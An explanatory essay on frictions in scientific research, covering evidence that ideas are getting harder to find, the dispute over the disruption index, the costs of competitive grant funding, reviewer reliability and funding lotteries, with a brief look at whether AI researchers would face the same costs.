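# Frictions in scientific research and how they limit the rate of discovery

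## What counts as a friction and how scientific progress is measured

Scientific research turns time, money and equipment into knowledge that other people can use, but some of these inputs are lost. Experiments give unreliable results, sound findings go unread, and funders choose the weaker of two projects. A friction is a loss or delay, beyond what the problem itself imposes, in turning research effort into reliable, usable knowledge. Researchers in two fields study these losses. Metascience applies scientific methods to research itself, and economists of innovation examine why rich countries employ more and more researchers without growing faster.

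People in both fields disagree about how much frictions matter. Some think funding bodies, journals and universities waste much of the effort. Others think knowledge becomes harder to extend as it accumulates, however well people organise the work. A third group blames human habits of reasoning and expects a more capable reasoner (a person, group or machine that draws better or faster conclusions from the same evidence) to avoid most of the problem. A fourth group disagrees with all three and argues that experiments and validation limit the speed of progress, whoever does the thinking.

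### One project from question to use

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a particular gene contributes to a disease. It has to choose that question over others, win funding for it, design and run the experiments, analyse the data, publish, persuade colleagues, and then wait for other groups to build on the result. Effort can be wasted at every step.

Career incentives already influence which questions scientists study. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Rzhetsky and colleagues on how biomedical experiments cluster around molecules that the field already considers important. A laboratory may choose a well-known gene over an obscure one that would teach more, because the well-known gene is more likely to lead to a publication. If enough laboratories do the same, the whole field shifts toward less informative questions.

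Matt Faherty interviewed 31 people who had worked for the US National Science Foundation or received its money. According to Curry (2026) in *Meta Morsels 3*, he concluded that he had no good model for judging the quality of research output and doubted that anyone else had one. A funder that lacks such a model can reject the better proposal year after year without finding out.

Poor design can waste an entire project. Roberts and colleagues examined more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor, none had produced a clinically useful tool, because the methods were flawed. Simpler errors can occur during analysis. Excel converted gene names such as Septin 2 into dates, and a 2016 study found errors of this kind in about one in five genetics papers.

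Friction in publishing usually takes the form of delay. Vincent Holst and colleagues sent *Nature* a critique of a famous paper in 2023, and the journal took almost three years to publish it, according to their university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Scientists have cited the original paper more than 1,000 times.

New findings also take time to be accepted. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and co-authors traced the careers of 12.5 million scientists and found that older researchers more often criticise newer papers, often citing older work as evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*. Some of that criticism is presumably right, so it counts as a friction only when the doubt continues after the grounds for it are gone.

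Finally, other laboratories have to be able to use the result. Gabelica and colleagues looked at 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had pledged to share their data and code, and found that 93% of the authors did not share them. A second group that wants to extend the finding about the gene must then redo work the first group has already done.

### Where friction ends and difficulty begins

A friction is effort or delay that better-organised research could avoid. The effort a discovery would need even if research were perfectly organised is its intrinsic difficulty. If mice take eight months to develop a disease, a laboratory studying it in them has to wait, and that wait is part of the intrinsic difficulty. So are many failed experiments, because laboratories learn by testing plausible ideas that turn out to be false. But if a laboratory doesn't publish a failed result and three other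 groups repeat the experiment, the repeats are friction.

Real cases are harder to classify because nobody has observed perfectly organised research. Before plate tectonics, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of papers in that tradition would have led them to moving continents. Part of the delay was intrinsic because somebody had to gather the evidence. Any time the field spent on the old account after the evidence warranted a serious alternative was friction, though historians can disagree about when that point came. Similarly, the years a student needs to understand a problem are intrinsic, but any years that a badly ordered curriculum adds are friction.

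### Why each advance costs more researcher time

Research effort has grown much faster than the progress it yields, and writers on the subject usually reach for one of three explanations.

One explanation is that institutions are at fault. Narayanan and Kapoor favour a version in which universities reward what they can count, namely papers and grants. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but scientists can still read only a limited number, so they overlook work that departs from the familiar canon. If this explanation is right, these problems are frictions that better rules could in principle remove.

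Another explanation is that earlier generations made the easy discoveries, leaving ones that take more effort. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) describes this idea before questioning it. If the idea is right, the extra effort is intrinsic and no reform will remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that science keeps opening new fields, such as molecular biology and computer science, and that people have declared a field exhausted just before a revolution in it, as with physics in the 1890s. They consider the idea at most a partial explanation, within individual fields.

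The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a researcher must learn before reaching the edge of a field. According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones presented evidence that would-be innovators need more training and narrower specialisation than they used to. In VoxEU's *Ideas aren't running out, they are getting more expensive to find*, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who measured the fall in research productivity, also point to longer university studies. This burden is distinct from discoveries themselves getting harder. The next discovery may be no harder than the last for someone who already knows enough to see it, but researchers take longer to learn that much.

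Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Something is getting harder to find but it's not ideas*, argues that growth figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. He compares the economy to a car, where fuel is research effort, speed is the level of the economy, and acceleration is its growth. The driver burns many times more fuel than in 1930 and gets the same acceleration or less. Bloom and colleagues infer that the faster the car is already going, the more fuel each further gain in speed takes. But a hill, a rougher road or a worn engine could equally explain the extra fuel.

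The algebra behind the comparison is short. Write A for the stock of ideas and R for the number of researchers. In the model that Tabarrok discusses,

growth rate of A = constant × R^δ ÷ A^β

and output depends on A^σ. The exponent δ captures how well researchers work in large numbers, σ how well the economy turns ideas into output, and β how much harder ideas get as they accumulate. Bloom and colleagues set δ and σ to one and obtain a β of around 3. Tabarrok's complaint is that many combinations of the three numbers fit the same data. Halve σ, for instance, and the β that fits falls to about 1.5.

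He is right about that, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in his title. If the three exponents and the constant stay fixed, and δ and σ are above zero, β cannot be zero, because growth would then have risen with R, and it has not. To deny that ideas get harder to find at all, one has to suppose that something else gets worse every year. A reader raised the related objection that Bloom and colleagues find the same pattern in computer chips, and society hardly resists better chips. Tabarrok largely agreed and conceded that the title was hyperbolic. He added that returns may fall within every field but hold steady overall if new fields keep opening.

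### Economic yardsticks

Economists usually treat total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, as a proxy for technology. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, labour by 1% and capital by 3%. If labour earns two thirds of national income and capital one third, the two inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of the growth. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity.

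Total factor productivity is a remainder, so it includes everything that nobody measured separately. If regulation or culture keeps a good invention out of use, the figure stays flat even though the research went well. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay relays the remark that total factor productivity grows slowly in Venezuela, yet nobody thinks ideas are harder to find there. The figure also misses knowledge that nobody sells, such as a better account of the early universe.

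Narrower measures are more closely tied to the research. Bloom and colleagues used the density of transistors on a chip, crop yields and life expectancy. Each measure covers only its own field, and the choice of scale matters a great deal, as the OECD notes in its account of the dispute over their study. If a plant breeder adds two bushels an acre every year, yields grow by 2% a year when they are at 100 bushels but by only 1% when they reach 200, so her productivity halves when measured in percentages even though it is unchanged in bushels.

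### Yardsticks from inside science

Other measures use the scientific record itself. Paper counts are unsuitable because they measure output rather than progress. *Science is getting harder* compiles several alternatives, most of which show the same trend as the economic figures. One is the age of prizewinning work. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries behind that year's Nobel prizes dated from the preceding 20 years, but by 2015 the share was 50%. This could mean that scientists are making fewer great discoveries, or only that great discoveries are recognized more slowly.

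The best-known measure of this family is the disruption index, or CD index. It rests on how later authors cite a paper. If they cite it without the older works in its reference list, it seems to have replaced them; if they cite it together with those works, it seems to have built on them. To score a paper, take everything that appears in the five years after it and count three groups: F, the later papers that cite it but none of its references; B, those that cite both; and P, those that cite only its references. Then

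CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + P)

With F = 6, B = 2 and P = 12, the score is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. The scale runs from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive). If a paper has no recorded references, B and P are zero by definition, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1.

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to some 22 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 2.9 million patents from 1980 to 2010. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) summarises the result as a fall of around 90% in the average score. A 2021 preprint of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, reports that the fall was steepest in the early years. It also reports that the vocabulary of titles narrowed, which is evidence that does not depend on citations. Disruptive work continued, but as a smaller share of a much larger literature.

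In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) attributed the decline to papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1. A bug in plotting software had dropped 972,161 of these papers from a chart in the original study, though not from its averages. In an open database called SciSciNet, 97% of papers with this score had no recorded references. The team opened 100 of them and found that 93 did list references, which were missing from the database. Missing references are more common in old records, so on this reading the decline reflects better record-keeping. When the team excluded the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

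Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, accept that the chart was faulty but reject the critics' other objections. When they removed every paper without references from the critics' database, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, slightly more than the shift toward citing older papers over the same period. They also criticized the database itself, because a fifth of the works they could match were not research and the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the critics' 100 papers, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, the closed database used in the original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

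That last check considerably weakens the charge against the 2023 paper. Still, excluding papers with no references does not catch an old paper that is missing half of them, which also looks more disruptive than it was. *Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critique appeared under a milder title, in which artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, but Vrije Universiteit Brussel still maintains that almost all of the decline disappears. The university does not claim that science has become more groundbreaking. According to *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst says his team has reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that the critique holds, while Funk says they did the reconstruction improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the licence kept Park and colleagues from sharing the data.

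*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 other studies, and the large majority report a decline in disruptiveness. Some of these are based on patent texts or product features instead of citations. Exceptions to the decline include fetal surgery and recent AI research. However, the list is not an independent assessment, because Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors and the search began from papers that cite their work and three related articles.

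The index may not measure innovation even when the data are clean. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, ranked countries by their share of papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%; China had 26.9%. They suspect that the scores reflect citing habits in small or poorly funded research systems. The index can also misjudge individual papers. Two teams announced the same new particle in November 1974 and cited each other. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that this mutual citation dropped both papers from the top 4% of scores to the bottom 1%. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, does not count as disruptive either. Funk himself told the science writer Nicola Jones that citations are "kind of far from the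 thing that we really want to measure".

So the index has probably fallen, though by how much is disputed, and it is at best a loose guide to progress. The economic figures are better evidence that each advance costs more, but neither type of measure can separate friction from intrinsic difficulty. Even a perfect measure would not show whether the obstacles that hold back today's scientists would also hold back a more capable reasoner. Nor would it show whether removing frictions would permanently speed up the growth of knowledge or only produce a one-time gain.

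## The view that institutions and incentives waste much of the effort

Reformers start from the fact that people designed the grant systems, journals and promotion rules that scientists work under, and could have designed them differently. They argue that funders and universities adopted most of these without testing alternatives, so better ones may well exist.

The physicist Michael Nielsen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the scientists rated later discoveries about as important as earlier ones, even though research effort had grown. Wasteful institutions and harder discoveries would explain this result equally well, as they would the growth figures that Tabarrok discusses. Reformers therefore need evidence about the institutions themselves.

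Nielsen and the technologist Kanjun Qiu later set out a plan for getting it in their essay *A Vision of Metascience*. They call for research environments that differ far more from one another, and for "metascience entrepreneurs", people who try to improve how science is organised in ways that can spread. A Marginal Revolution post about the essay, also titled *A Vision of Metascience* (2022), highlights their idea of funding the proposals that reviewers disagree about most. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 7, 7 and 7 out of ten and another 10, 6 and 2. An ordinary funder would pick the first for its higher average, but Nielsen and Qiu's funder would pick the second, on the theory that a project some experts love and others hate is more likely to succeed spectacularly.

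Nobody knows which funder would do better, and reformers consider this ignorance scandalous in itself. Funders almost everywhere rely on competitive peer review, but *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* points out that there is very little scientific evidence that it is the best way to distribute money. Bad incentives may also encourage unreliable studies and protect old theories, but reformers have the clearest mechanism and the most data for their case about funding.

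### What it costs to compete for a grant

Faculty at leading US universities spend on average 8% of their working time, or 19% of their research time, preparing grant proposals, according to a survey cited in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019). In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (2013), Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian researchers spent 550 working years on the 3,727 proposals they sent to the country's main medical funder in a single round. That is about 34 working days per proposal, and roughly four in five proposals failed.

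Administration also takes up researchers' time. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US universities and federal agencies, researchers estimated that proposals, reports and other requirements took up about 44% of their time on federally funded projects. That estimate may be inaccurate because people remember their hours poorly, and not all of the time is friction, since some of the requirements protect patients or laboratory animals.

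Gross and Bergstrom use the economic theory of contests to explain why the time spent writing proposals is so hard to cut. A funder wants the projects with the most scientific value but can only see proposals. Good ideas are easier to write strong proposals about than poor ones, so a proposal's strength is some evidence of the idea's quality. A stronger proposal also takes more time to write, so each scientist weighs the chance of winning against the research she gives up.

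Suppose 100 laboratories have ideas worth between 0.25 and 1 unit of science, with poor ideas common and excellent ones rare. The funder can pay for 15, and for simplicity its reviewers rank proposals perfectly. With the values Gross and Bergstrom chose for illustration, the idea at the cut-off is worth about 0.71 units. If writing a winning proposal took away less research than that, laboratories just below the cut-off would also apply. Those above it therefore have to write stronger proposals to stay ahead, until a laboratory at the cut-off gives up as much research to write its proposal as the grant would fund.

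Laboratories with better ideas reach the same standard more cheaply. In this example, writing costs a laboratory with an idea of value v

cost = (value at the cut-off)² ÷ v

so a laboratory whose idea is worth 0.9 loses about 0.56 units of research to writing and comes out 0.34 ahead. The table shows the averages for this and three other ways of running the competition.

| Who receives the money | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per funded project | Net gain |
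|---|---|---|---|
| The best 45 of 100 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| The best 15 of 100 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| The best 15, when winning also brings prestige worth 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| 15 drawn by lot from the best 45 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

A more selective funder gets better projects, but the effort of writing proposals rises faster than the projects' value. Prestige makes this worse, because scientists will sacrifice research for a promotion that does nothing for science. In the third row, science would be better off if the funder gave the money away at random. RAND's *Modelling changes to UKRI's Full Economic Costing policy* (2026) concludes that leading British universities would respond relatively little to changes in the share of a project's cost that the state covers, because awards also bring prestige and career advantages.

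A lottery helps because it makes entry less valuable. If a laboratory that qualifies has only a one in three chance of the money, it will put only a third as much effort into qualifying. The funder gives up some quality, since the average project is now worth 0.66 instead of 0.81.

Gross and Bergstrom did not fit these numbers to data, so the example shows how a loss could arise but gives little evidence of its size. The assumption that reviewers never make mistakes is also unrealistic, because laboratories that were going to lose would then never apply. Unreliable reviewers reduce the waste among the strongest applicants, who gain little from polishing an excellent proposal if reviewers can't tell it from a very good one.

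In the model, effort depends on what a grant is worth and how many there are, so shorter forms should save little time. This prediction has some real-world support. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications, and researchers spent more time on them. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation tried a two-stage process that started with short proposals, but it didn't meaningfully reduce the total workload and they dropped it.

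In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, Myers (2022) questions whether writing grant proposals takes time away from research. Using survey data on how scientists spend their time, he found that those who did more fundraising did not do significantly less research, and he argues that grant writing has scientific value of its own. Gross and Bergstrom partly allow for this by assuming that writing sharpens scientists' ideas enough to offset a third of the effort it takes. In their model, this benefit doesn't reduce the net loss, because scientists respond by writing more.

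Myers's finding about hours is harder to answer. If scientists write proposals in the evenings or instead of teaching, research loses less than the model implies. But people who work very long hours may write more proposals and also do more research, and comparing them with colleagues who work less would then hide the trade-off each person faces between the two.

Competition for research grants has become much tighter in Europe. The European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research, received 7,710 applications for about 373 starting grants in its 2027 round, a projected success rate of 4.8%, according to Times Higher Education's *MSCA reports 20 per cent jump in doctoral network applications*. Applications rose by 60% in a year, probably in part because of wider eligibility rules, which The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*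 describes. Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success* reports that panels used to discuss 50 to 150 proposals in a week and now face more than 250. The council planned to make unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying, but mostly withdrew the plan after more than 1,000 scientists protested.

The protest is understandable, because each scientist improves her own chances by applying more often. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. More proposals mean more writing and reviewing, but total funding stays the same.

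### Whether reviewers can find the best proposals

The time spent competing might be justified if it reliably identified the best research. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two scores for the same application were on average no closer together than two scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so reviewers were only comparing good proposals with other good ones, but a funder with little money has to make the same comparison.

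British evidence is a little more encouraging. The UK Metascience Unit, in *A year in metascience (2025)*, measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement. With three reviewers per proposal the score was 0.4, and with nine it was 0.7. A standard formula relates the reliability of an averaged score to the agreement r between single reviewers:

reliability with n reviewers = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

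If r is 0.2, the formula gives 0.43 for three reviewers and 0.69 for nine, close to what the unit found. So if the unit's figures describe averaged scores, one reviewer's opinion is a very weak guide to another's, and a typical panel of three reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, points out that funders already struggle to find reviewers, so finding nine per proposal would be hard. Agreement among reviewers also doesn't show that their scores are accurate, since nine experts could agree because they share a prejudice against unusual work. A funder who followed Nielsen and Qiu would treat disagreement among reviewers as useful information. Testing whether the scores are accurate would require funding a range of proposals regardless of score and seeing which ones succeeded.

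### Longer, freer and faster grants

The best-known evidence that another kind of funding works better comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues describe the institute as tolerating early failure, rewarding long-term success and giving its investigators great freedom to experiment. The NIH grants had short review cycles, fixed deliverables and little tolerance for failure at renewal.

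Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records resembled those of Howard Hughes investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed over time, so that neither would look better just because it had always published more. The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the NIH scientists, and they moved into new lines of research.

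The main objection is that the institute may select scientists who would have done better anyway. It looks for people who are about to do great work, and its judges may see promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. The institute's support is also generous, so part of the difference may come from money rather than freedom.

Another objection is that scientists may cite Howard Hughes investigators more because the appointment is prestigious. Azoulay tested this by looking at papers that investigators had published before their appointment. Prestige should have raised citations to those papers too, but the increase was small and brief. This answers the objection about citations well, but it doesn't address selection. According to Nintil's *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience*, people in the field generally agree that the study wouldn't change a doubter's mind.

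Selection can produce strange results even in careful comparisons. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) compared applicants who had narrowly won funding with those who had narrowly missed it. Among those who applied again, the initially unsuccessful applicants had higher citation impact. In *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, RoRI warns against concluding that rejection is good for scientists. Unsuccessful applicants were probably more likely to reapply if their work had gone well since.

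An ordinary grant may also do less for a scientist's output than people assume. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compares British applicants who won early-career awards with unsuccessful applicants, using weights to make the groups similar. Winning had no significant effect on publications or citations, but winners later brought in more research money.

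Critics also complain that funding is slow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*, which argues for reform, claims that even proof-of-concept ideas take at least a year to fund. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Collison, the economist Tyler Cowen and the biologist Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants to give scientists money within days. They later surveyed recipients and reported in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) that 32% said the money had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. One example was SalivaDirect, a successful spit test from Yale, whose developers couldn't get timely funding from their own school of public health.

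These answers came from grant recipients who were being questioned by their own funders. Nobody surveyed the applicants Fast Grants had turned down, and any delay looks worse in a pandemic than it would in ordinary research. The founders can reasonably reply that recipients know their own projects best. But even if a project would have died without the grant, the scientist might not have achieved less overall, because she would have worked on something else.

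### Lotteries and trials

Lotteries appeal to researchers partly because random choice removes the selection problem. If a funder picks winners at random, winners and losers should differ only by chance, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the money.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013 for applications that had passed an initial review. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of the applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations, so the money made no clear difference. These estimates are very uncertain, and the one for papers is compatible with anything from a third fewer to 39% more.

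Barnett admits in Median Watch's *Negative results* that the trial was smaller than the team had hoped and that repeat applications complicated it. On the website of the Oxford research centre HERC, the team calls the result inconclusive and the trial a proof of concept.

An earlier study of another New Zealand funder reached a different conclusion. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, by Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), used reviewers' evaluations to adjust for differences between winners and losers of Marsden Fund grants. According to Te Pūnaha Matatini, it found that a grant led to more papers and more citations. Both studies can be right, since they cover different funders and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. But both examine whether getting money helps a scientist, while a funder choosing between peer review and a lottery needs to know which method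 supports better research.

A German scheme offers better evidence on costs. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a foundation that holds its lottery before anyone writes a full proposal. In 2024 it received 6,033 expressions of interest of up to 1,500 characters each, drew 500 by lot, received 461 full proposals and funded 152. The scheme had €50 million to award. The team estimated that applying, reviewing and administration cost €4.19 million, 68% less than the €13.13 million they would have cost if everyone had gone straight to full proposals.

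The larger figure is hypothetical, simulated from applicants' own reports of their hours and of how likely they would have been to submit a full proposal without the lottery. Only about 16% of eligible applicants answered the survey. Applicants and their collaborators also reported spending about 11 hours between them on the short form, which suggests that people will put real effort into even a very brief application if the prize is large enough. The scheme funds innovation in teaching rather than research. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they expected, but nobody has shown that the funded projects turned out as well as they would have under ordinary review.

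The share of women among those funded rose from 38% before the lottery to 47% afterwards. These figures compare different years, and the earlier system was first come, first served, so they don't show how a lottery would compare with conventional peer review.

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, draws winners by lot from applications that its fellows judge good enough. In a recent round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. Each award is worth up to £10,000, so an application brings in at most £1,900 on average. A few extra days of writing or reviewing can easily cost more than that.

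The UK Metascience Unit ran simulations and trials of lotteries among proposals near the cut-off, and concluded in 2025 that there was not enough evidence to call them highly effective. Coe objects on principle, asking why, if a difference of 0.2 marks is too small to matter, the same isn't true of one mark or ten. Gross and Bergstrom's model suggests drawing the line where telling proposals apart is no longer worth the effort. By their reasoning, a lottery among a few borderline proposals would also save little effort, because most applicants would still compete as hard as before.

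The unit had more success with distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. In its trial, the process was 53–65% faster than usual, and decisions came about three months sooner. Of the applicants it surveyed, 88% said the process had improved their grant writing. But the trial covered a single call, and 66.2% of survey respondents doubted that the process would give them appropriate reviewers, as Coe reports. Applicants also have an incentive to mark down rivals. The government has nevertheless decided to use the method across all the UK's research councils, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

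A faster decision is useful, but it doesn't show that the chosen research was better. Larger trials may eventually test whether it was. UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit* lists large randomised trials of funding processes among the unit's tasks and reports a budget of £49 million for 2026 to 2030.

### How much reform could recover

If US faculty spent none of their research time on proposals, they would have about 23% more time for other research work, or 100 hours for every 81 they have now. The German figures imply a similar gain: after the estimated cost of applying, the lottery leaves about 92% of the budget's value, whereas conventional review would have left 74%, so the gain is roughly a quarter. Both numbers are best treated as upper limits for this kind of waste, since some proposal writing is useful and any replacement would also use some resources.

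A quarter more research time would be a large gain from changing some rules. But the time lost to proposals is far too little to explain why research effort has multiplied since 1930 while growth has not. Even if scientists in 1930 wrote no proposals, losing 19% of their research time would lower research productivity by only 19%.

Institutions could explain much more than that only if funders were choosing the wrong people and projects on a large scale. The losses could then be much bigger, because a single missed breakthrough can be worth more than thousands of hours of paperwork. The Howard Hughes study is the best evidence of such losses, but it can't separate the effect of freedom from the institute's skill at choosing talented scientists. Reformers have a strong case that grant competitions waste time, but their claim that funders pass over much better science is plausible but unproven.

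### Whether AI researchers would face the same costs

Nobody has measured these losses in an organisation staffed by AI researchers. Such an organisation could avoid most of the external losses if it had a large budget of its own. It could give its researchers long-term support, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, and it wouldn't have to wait a year for a funder to decide.

The organisation would still have to divide scarce laboratory space and computing time among its own projects, and if its AI researchers competed for them by writing proposals, the contest would return. Making proposals easier to write might not help much, because each competitor could respond by writing more, and someone would have to read it all. Mari Moora, a former European Research Council panel member, told ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* that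 AI was already a major factor in the surge of applications, and that many of those she suspected of being AI-written lacked original ideas. This is one reviewer's impression, and she had no way of confirming which applications AI had written. But if AI makes a poor idea as easy to write up as a good one, funders can no longer learn much about an idea from a well-written proposal.

The organisation could skip proposals and let a central planner assign the resources. The planner would need to predict which projects will succeed, and human reviewers do this badly. A more capable reasoner might do it better. Nine human reviewers are more reliable than three because some of their errors cancel out, but copies of one AI system are likely to make the same mistakes, so asking many copies would be a poor substitute for asking many people.

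## The view that knowledge itself becomes harder to extend

Some economists think that even a well-run field would need more and more researchers to keep up its pace, which would mean that badly run institutions are not the whole problem. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected the main evidence for this view in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They published a revised version with the same main result in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

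They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. Many theories of growth treat it as constant, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. In *Draft for comment*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, quotes a calculation by the blogger Scott Alexander. Growth was about 2% a year in 1930, and the number of researchers has risen 25-fold since. If research productivity had stayed constant, the economy would now grow by 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million in 2018.

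### Measuring progress and effort

Bloom and colleagues mostly count researchers by dividing a field's spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of male graduates. If a company spends $10 million a year when graduates earn $50,000, it has 200 effective researchers. This measure includes spending on equipment as well as staff. It also gives less weight to weaker recruits if they earn less.

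Progress is harder to define, and the team measured it differently in each field. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Field and period | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | R&D of chip firms and their suppliers | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Seed research | −9.9% | 7 |
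| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Seed and crop-protection research | +1.3% | (rising) |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Number of US approvals | Drug companies' R&D | −3.5% | 20 |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | All publications | −0.6% | 116 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | Publications on clinical trials | −7.2% | 10 |
| Listed US firms, three decades | Growth in sales | Each firm's R&D | −11.1% | 6 |
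| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | Growth in total factor productivity | Spending on R&D and other intellectual property | −5.3% | 13 |

The chip industry has the cleanest data. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, which is growth of 35% a year if it compounds continuously. Meanwhile the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. The same growth from 18 times the effort means that research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by about 6.8% a year. At that rate it halves in

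0.693 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 10 years

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Research productivity in chips fell quickly from year to year because the industry advanced quickly, but it fell unusually little with each doubling of chip density. Over 43 years the industry doubled density about 21 times, and each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the last. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping growth at the same rate takes roughly ten times as many researchers each time total factor productivity doubles. They suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to justify the expense of the research.

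The size of the fall also depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so much of its later spending probably had little to do with transistor density. When the team weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors, the fall shrank from 18-fold to 8-fold. A broader count of research raised the estimate to 26-fold.

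In farming, the effective number of people working on corn seed rose 23-fold while yield growth slowed, so research productivity fell 52-fold. Including research on herbicides and pesticides reduces the fall to 12-fold. For cotton, research productivity fell on the narrower count but rose on the broader one, the only exception to the decline in the team's main results.

For medicine, the team estimated the years of life saved when a disease's death rate falls. They multiplied the disease's share of all deaths, the years of life lost by each person who dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes 20% of deaths, takes ten years of life from each person it kills, and its death rate falls by 5%, the gain is 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. They then divided the years saved by the number of publications on the disease, which they used because they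 could not find research spending broken down by disease.

The number of publications is the weakest measure of effort in the study. If universities reward paper counts, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain, scientists have reason to split one project into several papers. Research productivity would then appear to fall even if the same people did the same work with the same results. The measured decline also depends heavily on which publications are counted. For all cancers together, productivity fell 1.2-fold per publication but 4.8-fold per clinical trial publication.

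Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity across the whole economy, where new fields could make up for declines in old ones. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, so new fields have not fully made up for the declines.

The national figure could also mislead because a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each may not have risen. The case studies address this, because they find more researchers and falling productivity within single products. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that all the extra researchers might still have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new ones as productively as ever. They consider this unlikely, since more people would normally go into both kinds of work as the population grows.

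### Why the next discovery might cost more

One proposed mechanism is that researchers make the easier discoveries first. They don't need to know in advance which discoveries are easy. Suppose chemists test compounds one after another, and a compound counts as progress only if it beats every earlier one. If the compounds come in random order, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. The expected number of improvements after n tests is

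1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which comes to about 2.9 after ten tests, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. The chemists work equally well throughout and waste nothing, yet each improvement takes far more tests than the last.

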